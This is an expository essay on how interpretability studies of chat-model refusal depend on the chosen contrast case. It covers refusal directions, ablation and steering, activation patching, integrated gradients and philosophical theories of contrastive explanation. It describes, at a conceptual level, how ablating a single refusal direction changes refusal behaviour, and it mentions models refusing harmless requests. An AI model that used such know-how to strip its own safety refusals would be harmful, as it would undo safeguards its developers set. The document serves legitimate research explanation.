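# How the choice of contrast case shapes what interpretability says about refusal

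## What is a contrast case, and where does one enter a study of refusal?

Chat models such as ChatGPT answer most requests and refuse some. If a user types "Tell me how to make a bomb", the model will usually apologize and give no instructions. Developers train models to behave this way, but they don't write the internal steps that lead to a refusal, and they can't read them directly from the finished model. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for these steps in the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply.

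The numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Much of the model's internal activity during the bomb request is related to English, commands, the chat layout or the subject of bombs, and would be much the same if the model were about to answer. Researchers therefore nearly always compare the refused request with something else, called the contrast case, and study the difference. The contrast case can be another prompt, a set of prompts, or an internal state taken from elsewhere. Whatever the two sides share drops out of the difference, and everything else remains, whether or not it is related to refusal.

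### From a prompt to a next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. These markers are also tokens, and the model performs computations at each one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, take their measurements at the template tokens after the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

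The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe in turn. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP) then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update is a plain sum:

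stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written to it so far, and researchers can ask how much each part contributed. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position, in the stream or inside one of the blocks.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. At the end of the bomb request, the high-scoring tokens are typically ones that open an apology, such as "Sorry" or "I". After a request for a pie recipe, they are tokens like "Sure" or "Here".

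### What counts as a refusal

The clearest case of refusal is what Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call a hard refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Their team at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that omits operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. The high-level answer is harder to classify because it declines part of the request and grants the rest.

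Researchers who grade replies have to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, a study of models that refuse harmless requests, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) use three grades: full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. They count a reply that first declines and then answers as a partial refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a finer rubric, with four types of refusal and five of compliance.

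Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals based on safety, content policy, missing capability and underspecified requests. A model may also decline because it does not know the answer. Most research on refusal concerns harmful requests, and "refusal" without further qualification means refusal of such requests.

### Four methods

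Input attribution divides a model's output score among the tokens of the prompt to show which words contributed most. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in small steps from a reference input, called the baseline, to the real input and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the scores at the real input and the baseline. Other methods mask one word at a time and observe how the output changes, or compute each word's share by a rule from cooperative game theory (SHAP). Yuan, Nie and colleagues apply all three to refusals.

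A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Arditi and colleagues average over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and at each template position after the instruction, and then select one of the resulting vectors. Such a direction is a refusal direction if moving activations along it raises or lowers refusal. The two usual tests are steering and ablation. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour changes. Ablation removes something, or replaces it with a neutral value, to see what depends on it. For a unit direction *r*, ablation turns each activation *x* into *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*, which has no component along *r*. Using these tests, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in language models.

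A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The common linear form multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training needs labelled examples from at least two classes, and choosing the second class means choosing a contrast case. The classes are usually harmful and harmless prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) instead trains a probe to separate a small model's refusals from its wrong answers, a contrast that does not involve harm.

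Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to refusal, researchers would run the model on the bomb request and save its activations, then run it on the pie request while overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. They would check how the output changes and repeat this for every layer and position of interest. If a single replacement makes the model refuse to explain pies, the activation was enough to cause refusal in that setting. Copying from the pie run into the bomb run tests whether the original activation was needed for refusal. Researchers use patching to look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour.

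### Where the comparison enters

A contrast case enters most visibly as the prompt or pool of prompts that the harmful ones are compared with. The "refusal direction" is computed by subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one, so it depends equally on both, although its name refers to only one half and papers tend to describe the harmful data more carefully. Arditi and colleagues also use harmless instructions to select one vector from many candidates. They require that adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless instructions, and that ablating it changes the model's output on harmless instructions very little. Both checks use prompts from the same general dataset that supplied the harmless average.

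A comparison also enters through the value that replaces an activation, because researchers can't remove an activation from a running model without putting another value in its place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe replacing it with zeros, its average over a dataset, or the activation from another prompt. In a further variant, the researcher adds random noise to the prompt's input vectors, runs the model, and puts back saved activations from the undisturbed run to see which of them restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model, but they generally recommend using another prompt.

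Then there is the output. To say that a patch or a direction "increased refusal", a researcher needs a number, and reading the whole reply each time is slow. The common shortcut is to score the first token of the reply. A logit difference is the model's score for one next token minus its score for another, such as "Sorry" minus "Sure". Anything that raises both tokens equally cancels out. The rival token here plays the part of a foil, the outcome that did not happen in a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Studies of refusal choose quite different rivals:

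- *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) scores eight refusal openers, among them "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", against eight compliance openers, among them "Sure", "Here" and "Step".
- Arditi and colleagues add up the probability of a model's typical refusal openers and set it against the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. For some models the only opener on the list is "I", so that a reply beginning "I'd be happy to" would raise the refusal score as well.
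- *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* names no rival at all and takes the log-probability that the reply opens with "I can't", a phrase that accounts for about 88% of the refusals in its labelled data.

A contrast case enters least visibly when researchers sort the prompts. They can sort by a human label, harmful or harmless, or by what the model did, refused or accepted. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether models register harmfulness as something beyond refusing, which requires both sortings. Crossing them gives four groups: refused harmful prompts, accepted harmless ones, refused harmless ones and accepted harmful ones. Most comparisons use only the first two groups, in which label and behaviour coincide. Sometimes this is by design. Arditi and colleagues, for example, begin with labels but then drop from their validation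 and test sets the harmful prompts that score as accepted and the harmless prompts that score as refused.

### Kinds of contrast case

A matched pair is two prompts built to differ in one respect, such as harmfulness, and otherwise to agree in topic and wording. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" lets patching pick out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation picks out where the model stores the language of the prompt. For refusal, Yuan, Nie and colleagues build many of their unsafe prompts by changing a safe one as little as possible. For example, they turn a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights into one about strangling a person.

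Matched pairs take work to write, and many studies instead use an unmatched pool, a set of harmless prompts taken from a general dataset without controlling for topic or wording. The usual source is Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for training models. A typical item is a question about how many hours of sleep a person should get. The harmful prompts come from other collections, such as AdvBench. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this method, subtracting the average over 450 Alpaca prompts from the average over 450 AdvBench prompts. Two collections that different people wrote for different purposes will differ in more than harmfulness. The other differences may include subject, sentence form or length, and each is a confound, a property that differs between the compared sets along with the one under study.

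Sorting prompts by whether the model refuses them gives a separate kind of contrast case, because the researcher does not know in advance which group a prompt will fall into. Any human labeller would call "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" harmless. If the model refuses it, the researcher groups it with the bomb request, and if the model answers it, with the pie recipe. The same list of prompts can therefore yield different contrast cases for different models.

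A contrast case can be an average activation, which doesn't come from any single prompt. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a bread recipe, a train enquiry and a request for a poem, records the activation at one layer each time and takes the mean. The result is a typical state for that collection, and the researcher can use it to replace the activation in the bomb run. The mean depends on which prompts are in the collection, so an average over recipes would be a different contrast case from an average over computer code.

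Blank and zero inputs are meant to represent the absence of any signal. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that a black image can do this in image recognition, and it is still a valid input. For text, they recommend replacing every word with a vector of zeros. They point out that this is not a valid input, since no text produces it, but justify it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. An empty prompt, by contrast, has no words from the user but still includes the chat template, so a model can process it like any other conversation.

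### One request, four comparisons

Each of the four inputs below could serve as a contrast case for "Tell me how to make a bomb".

| Contrast case | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A pie request: "Tell me how to make a pie" | The object, and with it the harmfulness, the subject (weapons or food) and the expected reply | The sentence frame, the command, the wish for instructions |
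| A chemistry question: "What is table salt made of?" | Harmfulness, nearly all the words, the sentence form, the kind of answer wanted, the expected reply | A request for information, a loosely related field |
| A statement: "Bombs are explosive devices" | The request itself, the sentence form, most of the words | The subject, and the word "bomb" apart from its ending |
| An empty prompt | Everything the user wrote | The chat template |

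The pie request is the closest match of the four, but it still differs from the bomb request in several ways, even though only one word changes. A component that responds to the bomb request and not to the pie request might be tracking harm, weapons, or just the word "bomb". More pairs of the same form, with other harmful and harmless objects, would help rule out the last possibility, since no single word would then separate the two sides. But if every harmful object were a weapon and every harmless one a food, the extra pairs would not help much in telling whether the component tracks harm or weapons.

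The chemistry question is closer to the bomb request in subject than the pie request is, but further from it in wording. The bomb request is a command asking for a procedure, while the salt question asks for a fact, and a difference between the two could come from that alone. Rewording the question as "Tell me how to make table salt" would remove this confound, but it would also turn the question into another version of the pie request.

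The statement mentions the same subject as the request but doesn't ask for anything. It can help show whether a signal depends on the mention of bombs or on the request for instructions. But because the model has nothing to comply with, the expected reply is neither a refusal nor an acceptance in the ordinary sense, which makes a score such as "Sorry" minus "Sure" hard to interpret for the statement.

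If the contrast case is the empty prompt, every property of the bomb request is part of the difference, including that the user wrote English words at all. An attribution method with this baseline can still rank the words of the request by their contribution to "Sorry". But the ranking is for the broad question of why the model apologizes here and would not if there were no request, so "Tell", "me" and "how" may receive some of the contribution along with "bomb". If the baseline is the pie request, those three words are the same in both prompts, and integrated gradients assigns a contribution of exactly zero to any feature that matches the baseline.

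## Why would an explanation depend on what it is compared with?

"Tell", "me" and "how" can get no credit for a refusal against one baseline and some against another. Philosophers have studied the same kind of disagreement in everyday explanations since the 1970s, and many hold that the two answers can both be right because they answer different questions.

### Fact and foil

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. A peasant may blame a famine in India on the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame it on the government's failure to stock enough food. They need not disagree about what happened. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the drought is new this year. The official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries, and the drought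 doesn't explain that if those countries had one too. Philosophers call the event to be explained the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil".

Speakers often leave the foil unsaid and signal it by stress, a point Fred Dretske developed in *Contrastive Statements* (1972). Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* discusses a later example from Peter Achinstein. "Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death" sounds true, and "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at dusk* caused his death" sounds false, although both describe the same act of drinking. The foil is something like wine in the first sentence and some other hour in the second, and the hour made no difference to his death.

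When the person asking and the person explaining have different foils in mind, the explanation doesn't answer the question. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel tells of a priest who asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks instead of something else. Readers of refusal research can have the same problem. They may want to know why a model refuses instead of complying, but get an account of how it treats requests about bombs differently from requests about pies.

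In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) spelled out what a why-question leaves unsaid. Such a question has a topic (the fact), a contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the fact) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor can count as an answer. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses van Fraassen's example of a contrast class, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question might be why Adam ate the apple rather than threw it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question but not the second, since any fruit would have helped.

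Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a story in which a guest complains about the long shadow of a tower. The height of the tower and the angle of the sun explain the shadow. But if the builder chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, the shadow explains the height in a conversation about the builder's motives. Similarly, one could explain a refusal by the components that produced it or by the developers' reasons for training the model to refuse. Interpretability researchers mostly settle the relevance relation in advance, since they look for causes inside the model, but they are less explicit about the contrast class.

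### What an answer has to contain

Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) states his condition for a good answer, the Difference Condition. An answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must point to a difference between the causes of P and those of not-Q. It has to name something that helped to cause P, and the history of not-Q must lack a corresponding event.

In the standard example, Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, it doesn't explain the contrast, though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. Lipton points out that this reasoning closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for causes by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

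Applying the condition requires knowing which absence is the "corresponding" one. In another of Lipton's examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him and Oxford didn't. Cambridge didn't invite him either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton says that the relevant absence is usually clear in practice but offers no general definition. He also leaves open what to do when there are several differences, as there nearly always are. The bomb and pie requests differ in harmfulness, subject and expected reply, and the condition alone does not determine which of these to cite.

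*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reports a further requirement from Lipton's work, that fact and foil should have a largely similar history so that the differences stand out. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the foil is that she left it closed, we can imagine the same Elizabeth in the same room on the same afternoon, and "because she was hot" picks out a difference. If the foil is that she turned on the air conditioning, she was hot in both histories, so the heat cannot explain why she opened the door instead. The explanation might be that the air conditioning was broken. If the foil is that Michael opened the door, the heat may again be common to both histories, and the explanation might be that Elizabeth was sitting nearer.

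Now suppose someone asked why Elizabeth opened the door rather than Michael buying a boat in another city. The two histories share so little that an answer could cite hundreds of differences, with no reason to start with any of them. Using an unmatched pool of harmless prompts is somewhat like this, while using a matched pair is closer to comparing the open and closed door. But similarity can hide causes, because whatever the fact and foil share cannot appear in the answer. If a researcher compares a harmful question about weapons with a harmless question about weapons, the comparison can't show whether the subject of weapons contributes to the refusal.

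### Causation with four places

Lipton's condition is about explanation, and one could accept it while holding that causation itself has nothing to do with contrasts. Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), argued for a single account of both, based on how causes change probabilities. Schaffer, in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), then proposed that causation relates four things where most philosophers had assumed two:

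c rather than C* causes e rather than E*

Here c and e are the actual cause and effect, and C* and E* are non-empty sets of alternative events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes two views in which the causal relation has three places. One, inspired by van Fraassen, adds an alternative only to the effect, and the other, based on Hitchcock's work, adds one only to the cause.

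Schaffer's train example shows why both might be needed. A switch has three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. The setting caused them to arrive at the station if the alternative is broken, but not if the alternative is express, since they would have arrived anyway. Setting the switch to local rather than express did, however, cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. Schaffer offers a rough test for single alternatives: the four-place claim is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

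To apply this scheme to the bomb example, let c be the bomb request, c* the pie request, e a refusal and e* an answer. The model would have answered the pie request, so the claim passes. If c* is instead a request for landmine-making instructions, the model would also refuse it, so the claim that asking about a bomb rather than a landmine caused the model to refuse rather than answer fails.

James Woodward reaches a similar conclusion from experimental practice in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his interventionist theory, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. An experimenter can only change X from one value to another, so every intervention contrasts two values of the cause. Steering, ablation and activation patching are all meant to be interventions of this kind.

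Causal claims are harder to assess when the alternative is a set, such as a pool of prompts. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, concludes that causation is well defined only in uniform cases, where either all or none of the alternatives in C* are related in the right way to those in E*. Suppose a pool holds 100 harmless requests, of which the model answers 97 and refuses three. On Northcott's definition, it is then neither true nor false that sending the bomb request rather than something from the pool caused a refusal rather than an answer. Researchers can still compute the average activation over the pool, and the result will show no sign of this problem. Removing the refused requests, as Arditi and colleagues did for part of their data, would make the pool uniform in outcome.

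### One prompt with two outcomes, or two prompts

These accounts help to separate two questions that studies of refusal often treat as one. The first is why the model refused this prompt rather than answering it. The second is why it refused this prompt but answered that one. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes the two. The general forms below are theirs, with refusal examples added.

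| Type | General form | Refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why did the model refuse the bomb request? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have property P, rather than property Q? | Why did the model refuse the bomb request, rather than answer it? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have property P, while object b has property Q? | Why did the model refuse the bomb request, while it answered the pie request? |
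| T-contrast | Why does a have property P at one time, but property Q at another? | Why does the model refuse the bomb request now, when it answered it before safety training? |

A logit difference belongs to the P-contrast. Let *h*(bomb) be the vector from which the model computes its scores for the first token of the reply to the bomb request. Each token in the vocabulary has its own weight vector *w*, and its logit is the product *w*·*h* (some models add a further step, which does not matter here). So

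logit difference = (*w*(Sorry) − *w*(Sure)) · *h*(bomb)

There are two outcomes in this expression and only one prompt. A prompt pair gives the reverse. The difference in activations, *h*(bomb) − *h*(pie), has two prompts in it and no outcomes. That fits an O-contrast, but it includes everything that differs between the two prompts, whether or not it affects the reply. Researchers who patch between the two prompts and score the result by logit difference are combining both contrasts:

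(*w*(Sorry) − *w*(Sure)) · (*h*(bomb) − *h*(pie))

This equals the logit difference for the bomb request minus the logit difference for the pie request. It is the closest of the three to Schaffer's relation because it specifies alternatives to both the cause and the effect.

An invented example shows how the answers can come apart. Suppose three components of a model contribute directly to "Sorry" minus "Sure" as follows.

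| What the component responds to | Bomb request | Pie request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing instruction to be careful | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| A harmful aim | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| The subject, weapons or food | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The component that responds to the instruction contributes a third of the total push towards "Sorry", so it partly explains why the model refused the bomb request rather than answering it. It doesn't explain why the model treated the two requests differently, because it did the same thing both times. The component that responds to the subject may have very different activations for bombs and pies, and so account for much of *h*(bomb) − *h*(pie), without favouring either token. A study that measures only one of these contrasts can't be used to explain the other.

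Gijsbers argues that a question about two cases asks for two explanations. "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" asks why Smith got it rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. The two cases have the same possible outcomes, a different one occurred in each, and the same generalization should explain both. For the two requests, the generalization might be that the model refuses requests for help in making something dangerous and answers the rest. Requiring one generalization to cover both cases is demanding. If a model answered the pie request only because its training had included many recipes, the two runs would have separate explanations, and it would be misleading to treat the difference between them as one mechanism switched on and off.

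Lipton sees the second case as a stand-in. On this view, we would really like to know how Smith's past would have differed if Smith had not had paresis, but that question is too vague to answer because there are many ways not to get a disease. Comparing Smith with Jones makes it more definite. We hold fixed everything their pasts have in common, including similarities nobody knows about, and ask what else would have been different. Likewise, a researcher who compares the bomb and pie requests doesn't have to list everything the two runs have in common. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, which is impossible for patients. It is more nearly possible for a language model, since a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation in the second run, though the researcher still has to choose the new value.

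### Contrast in the explanation of AI systems

Miller did much to bring these ideas to AI researchers, who had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of the survey's four main findings was that people ask for explanations relative to a foil. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Saying that the animal has six legs is enough to answer "Why is this image labelled a beetle instead of a spider?", but an answer to "Why is this image labelled a beetle?" would also need to cover wings, eyes and stingers.

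Miller also warns against confusing a foil with the kind of counterfactual used to test causes. A foil is a different outcome, such as the label "spider". The counterfactual changes a possible cause, such as the number of legs in the picture, to test whether it led to the label. In a study of refusal, "Sure" can be a foil for "Sorry", while ablating a component tests whether that component caused the refusal.

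Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced a method based on the P-contrast in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, using a hiring decision as an example. An explanation of why a company hired Person X rather than not hiring them leaves out the fact that X applied, since X would have applied either way. An explanation of why it hired X rather than Y also leaves out X's relevant degree if Y has one too.

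Their method does the same for text classifiers. It subtracts the foil's weight vector from the predicted label's weight vector to get a direction *u*, as in the logit difference above. It keeps only the part of the internal vector *h* along *u*, because the rest adds equally to both labels' scores and cannot affect the choice between them. Ablating a direction instead removes the part along it and keeps the rest. To test whether the classifier relied on a feature of the text, they remove the feature and recalculate the predicted label's share of the two labels' combined probability. The size of the change measures how much the feature mattered for that label against that foil.

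In one experiment, Jacovi and colleagues used a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models trained on this task are known to predict entailment more readily when the second sentence reuses words from the first. The researchers removed the information about this overlap and looked at cases where the model had predicted entailment. The measure of overlap's effect, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.433 against the foil "neutral" and 0.006 against "contradiction". Whether overlap explains the prediction therefore depends on the foil, since it mattered a great deal to the choice between entailment and neutral but hardly at all to the choice between entailment and contradiction.

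This is good evidence that the foil can change a finding even when the model, the examples and the feature stay the same. Applying this to refusal takes some work. A classifier with three labels comes with a complete list of foils, but a chat model has no label for "answer", so the researcher has to decide which words or replies will stand for it.

### Does a contrast change the causes or only select among them?

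David Lewis would have disagreed with much of this, because he held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. That history includes every cause, so a fire's history includes the oxygen as well as the spark. On this view, a contrast affects which part of the history a speaker should report, but not what the causes are.

Lewis offered a rule for contrastive questions. To explain why E happened and not F, a speaker should name something that helped to cause E but would not have helped to cause F if F had happened instead. By this rule, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there and not to Oxford. A wish to be near friends does not, because he had friends at Oxford as well. Lipton objects that the rule counts too many causes as explanations. If both universities had invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would still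 satisfy the rule, since it would not have helped to cause him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

Schaffer replies to the more general claim that contrasts only affect what is worth mentioning. If that were so, a causal claim made against the wrong contrast should sound true but irrelevant. Schaffer's example of such a statement comes from Kierkegaard's madman, who keeps repeating that the earth is round. Listeners find this pointless, but they don't deny it. But people do deny that the tennis player John McEnroe's tension caused him to serve, while they accept that it caused him to serve awkwardly. Schaffer grants that such judgments are not decisive. They are evidence about how people use the word "cause", and a follower of Lewis can say that people use it loosely.

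For refusal research, it matters little which side is right. If Lewis is right, the model's refusal has a complete causal history that includes the word "Tell" as well as "bomb", but no current method reports all of it. Subtracting one set of activations from another excludes some causes before the researcher sees any result, so a follower of Lewis should read the result as a partial list of causes and ask what the subtraction left out.

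Another objection, from Dennis Temple's *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), is that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions reduce to plain ones. Gijsbers discusses a well-known counterexample from Lipton. A preference for contemporary plays may explain why Lipton went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why Lipton went out at all. John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replies that the preference does explain why Lipton went to see *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a person who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. This person's preference explains the choice between the two plays, but not why the person was in a theatre.

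According to Gijsbers, a person answering a contrastive question may assume that one of the two things happened, which a person answering a plain question may not do. This seems right, and it applies to the logit difference. A researcher who explains "Sorry" rather than "Sure" assumes that the reply opens with one or the other. The researcher does not have to explain why the model replies in English or in the voice of an assistant, though a full explanation of "Sorry" would have to cover both.

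In *The Idea of Contrastive Explanandum* (2007), Petri Ylikoski reverses Temple's reduction of contrastive questions to plain ones. Ylikoski holds that whatever we explain is best understood as a contrast between exclusive alternatives, so a plain question would be a contrastive one with the foil left out. Van Bouwel and Weber, however, think that some plain-fact questions have no hidden foil and are requests for an unbroken causal chain, often made out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A complete account of a refusal, from the prompt's tokens to the first word of the reply, might answer such a question. It would not need to mention a foil, although the researchers who worked it out would have needed many comparisons to find the steps.

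### Subjective, or incomplete?

The answer depends on the contrast, but choosing the contrast does not let the researcher choose the answer. In Schaffer's train example, the person asking may pick which settings to compare, but not where each setting sends the train. Schaffer argues that once someone has fixed which events are under consideration and which alternatives each of them has, it is an objective matter what would lead to what.

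*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) gives an example that does not involve human interests. One pair of genes determines whether a guinea pig is black or white. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. If an animal has BB, having BB rather than bb is a cause of its being black, but having BB rather than Bb is not, because it would have been black either way. Geneticists with different interests would agree that both claims are true. The statement that BB causes the animal to be black, with no alternative given, is true if the alternative is bb and false if it is Bb. Weber and De Bal call this statement confusing, and it is better described as incomplete than as subjective.

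They also point out that a white guinea pig is different. It has bb, and either alternative, BB or Bb, would have made it black, so "bb causes it to be white" needs no qualification. The same could hold for some findings about refusal. If a component turned out to matter against every sensible contrast case, a researcher could say that it matters without naming one. Showing this would require testing several contrast cases, because a study that used only one would be like a geneticist comparing BB with bb without looking at Bb.

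The researcher still chooses which comparison to make, and there can be good and bad reasons for that choice too. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would not help the owner much, since many of them also make the car run normally, and removing one might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A developer whose model refuses to explain how to "destroy" an inbox has a similar problem. Comparing that request with the bomb request would not help much, because the model refuses both. The developer needs to compare it with a harmless request that the model answers, preferably one about an inbox.

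## How much does the baseline change which words get the blame for a refusal?

A developer who wants to know why a model refused to explain how to "destroy" an inbox will probably ask first which word was to blame. Input attribution gives each word of the request a score. Each score measures a change from the baseline, so the developer has made a comparison even if the baseline was the software's default.

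### How integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients needs a score *f*, the real input *x* and a baseline *x*′. For refusal, *f* could be the logit difference "Sorry" minus "Sure". The attribution to feature *i* is

attribution to *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)] dα

The points *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) form a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). At each point, the derivative measures how fast the score would change if feature *i* alone increased a little. The integral averages these rates over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature *i* from the baseline to the input. A feature that matches the baseline therefore gets zero, however much the model depends on it.

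For language models, researchers usually calculate an attribution for every number in a token's vector and add them up to get one score per token. The points along the line between the baseline and the input are blends of two tokens' vectors, and most of them don't correspond to any text.

The attributions always satisfy one rule:

sum of all attributions = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

The method divides up the difference between the request's refusal score and the baseline's, not the request's score itself. Suppose the bomb request scores 6. If the baseline is an empty prompt that scores −2, the words of the request share 8 points. If the baseline is a request for landmine instructions that scores 5.5, they share half a point, although the model refuses the bomb request just as firmly.

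### Baseline Shapley values

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares this method with baseline Shapley values. These are based on the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, which divides a shared cost among players. To calculate them, a researcher also starts at a baseline, then switches the features to their real values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the score. The researcher repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's credits. The averages also add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

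Integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input together, while baseline Shapley moves them one by one. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we split each feature's change into many tiny steps and apply the Shapley procedure to the steps, the result approaches integrated gradients for a smooth function. When each feature changes in a single step, the two methods can differ. For example, *f* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 216 at the input (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 180 of this increase to *x*₁ and 36 to *x*₂, while baseline Shapley attributes 170 to *x*₁ and 46 to *x*₂.

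For images, they consider the one-by-one route less realistic because it mixes black pixels with pixels from the picture, whereas the straight line passes through darker versions of the same picture. For text, the one-by-one route may be the more realistic one. If the baseline for the bomb request is the pie request, every mixture along that route is an ordinary sentence, whereas the straight line passes through a point halfway between "bomb" and "pie", which is not a word.

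### One refusal, three baselines

A small example shows how much can depend on the baseline. Let the refusal score be *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the prompt names a harmful object, *x*₂ is 1 if it is phrased as a request for instructions, and each is 0 otherwise. The model refuses only when both are 1, as they are for "Tell me how to make a bomb", which is the input (1, 1).

The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which equals α and averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The same holds for *x*₂, so each feature gets 1/2. The line from (0, 1) runs through (α, 1), where the derivative with respect to *x*₁ is always 1. The object therefore gets 1, and the request form gets 0 because it doesn't change. With the baseline (1, 0), the object gets 0 and the request form gets 1. Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers in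 all three cases.

| Baseline | A prompt of this kind | Object | Request form | What the researcher is asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | "Pies are baked dishes" | 1/2 | 1/2 | Why does the model refuse this but not a harmless statement? |
| (0, 1) | "Tell me how to make a pie" | 1 | 0 | Why does it refuse this request but not a harmless request? |
| (1, 0) | "Bombs are explosive devices" | 0 | 1 | Why does it refuse a request about bombs but not a statement about them? |

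All three baselines score 0, so the attributions sum to 1 each time, and all three answers are correct. But a researcher who reported only that "the model refuses because of the word *bomb*" would be right about the second question and wrong about the third.

The baseline matters in this example because the two features interact. If the score were *x*₁ + *x*₂ instead, the object would get 1 under either baseline, (0, 0) or (0, 1). How much the baseline matters in a real model therefore depends partly on how strongly the words interact. Refusal seems likely to involve a lot of interaction, since a well-trained model should react to what someone wants to do with a bomb and not to the word alone.

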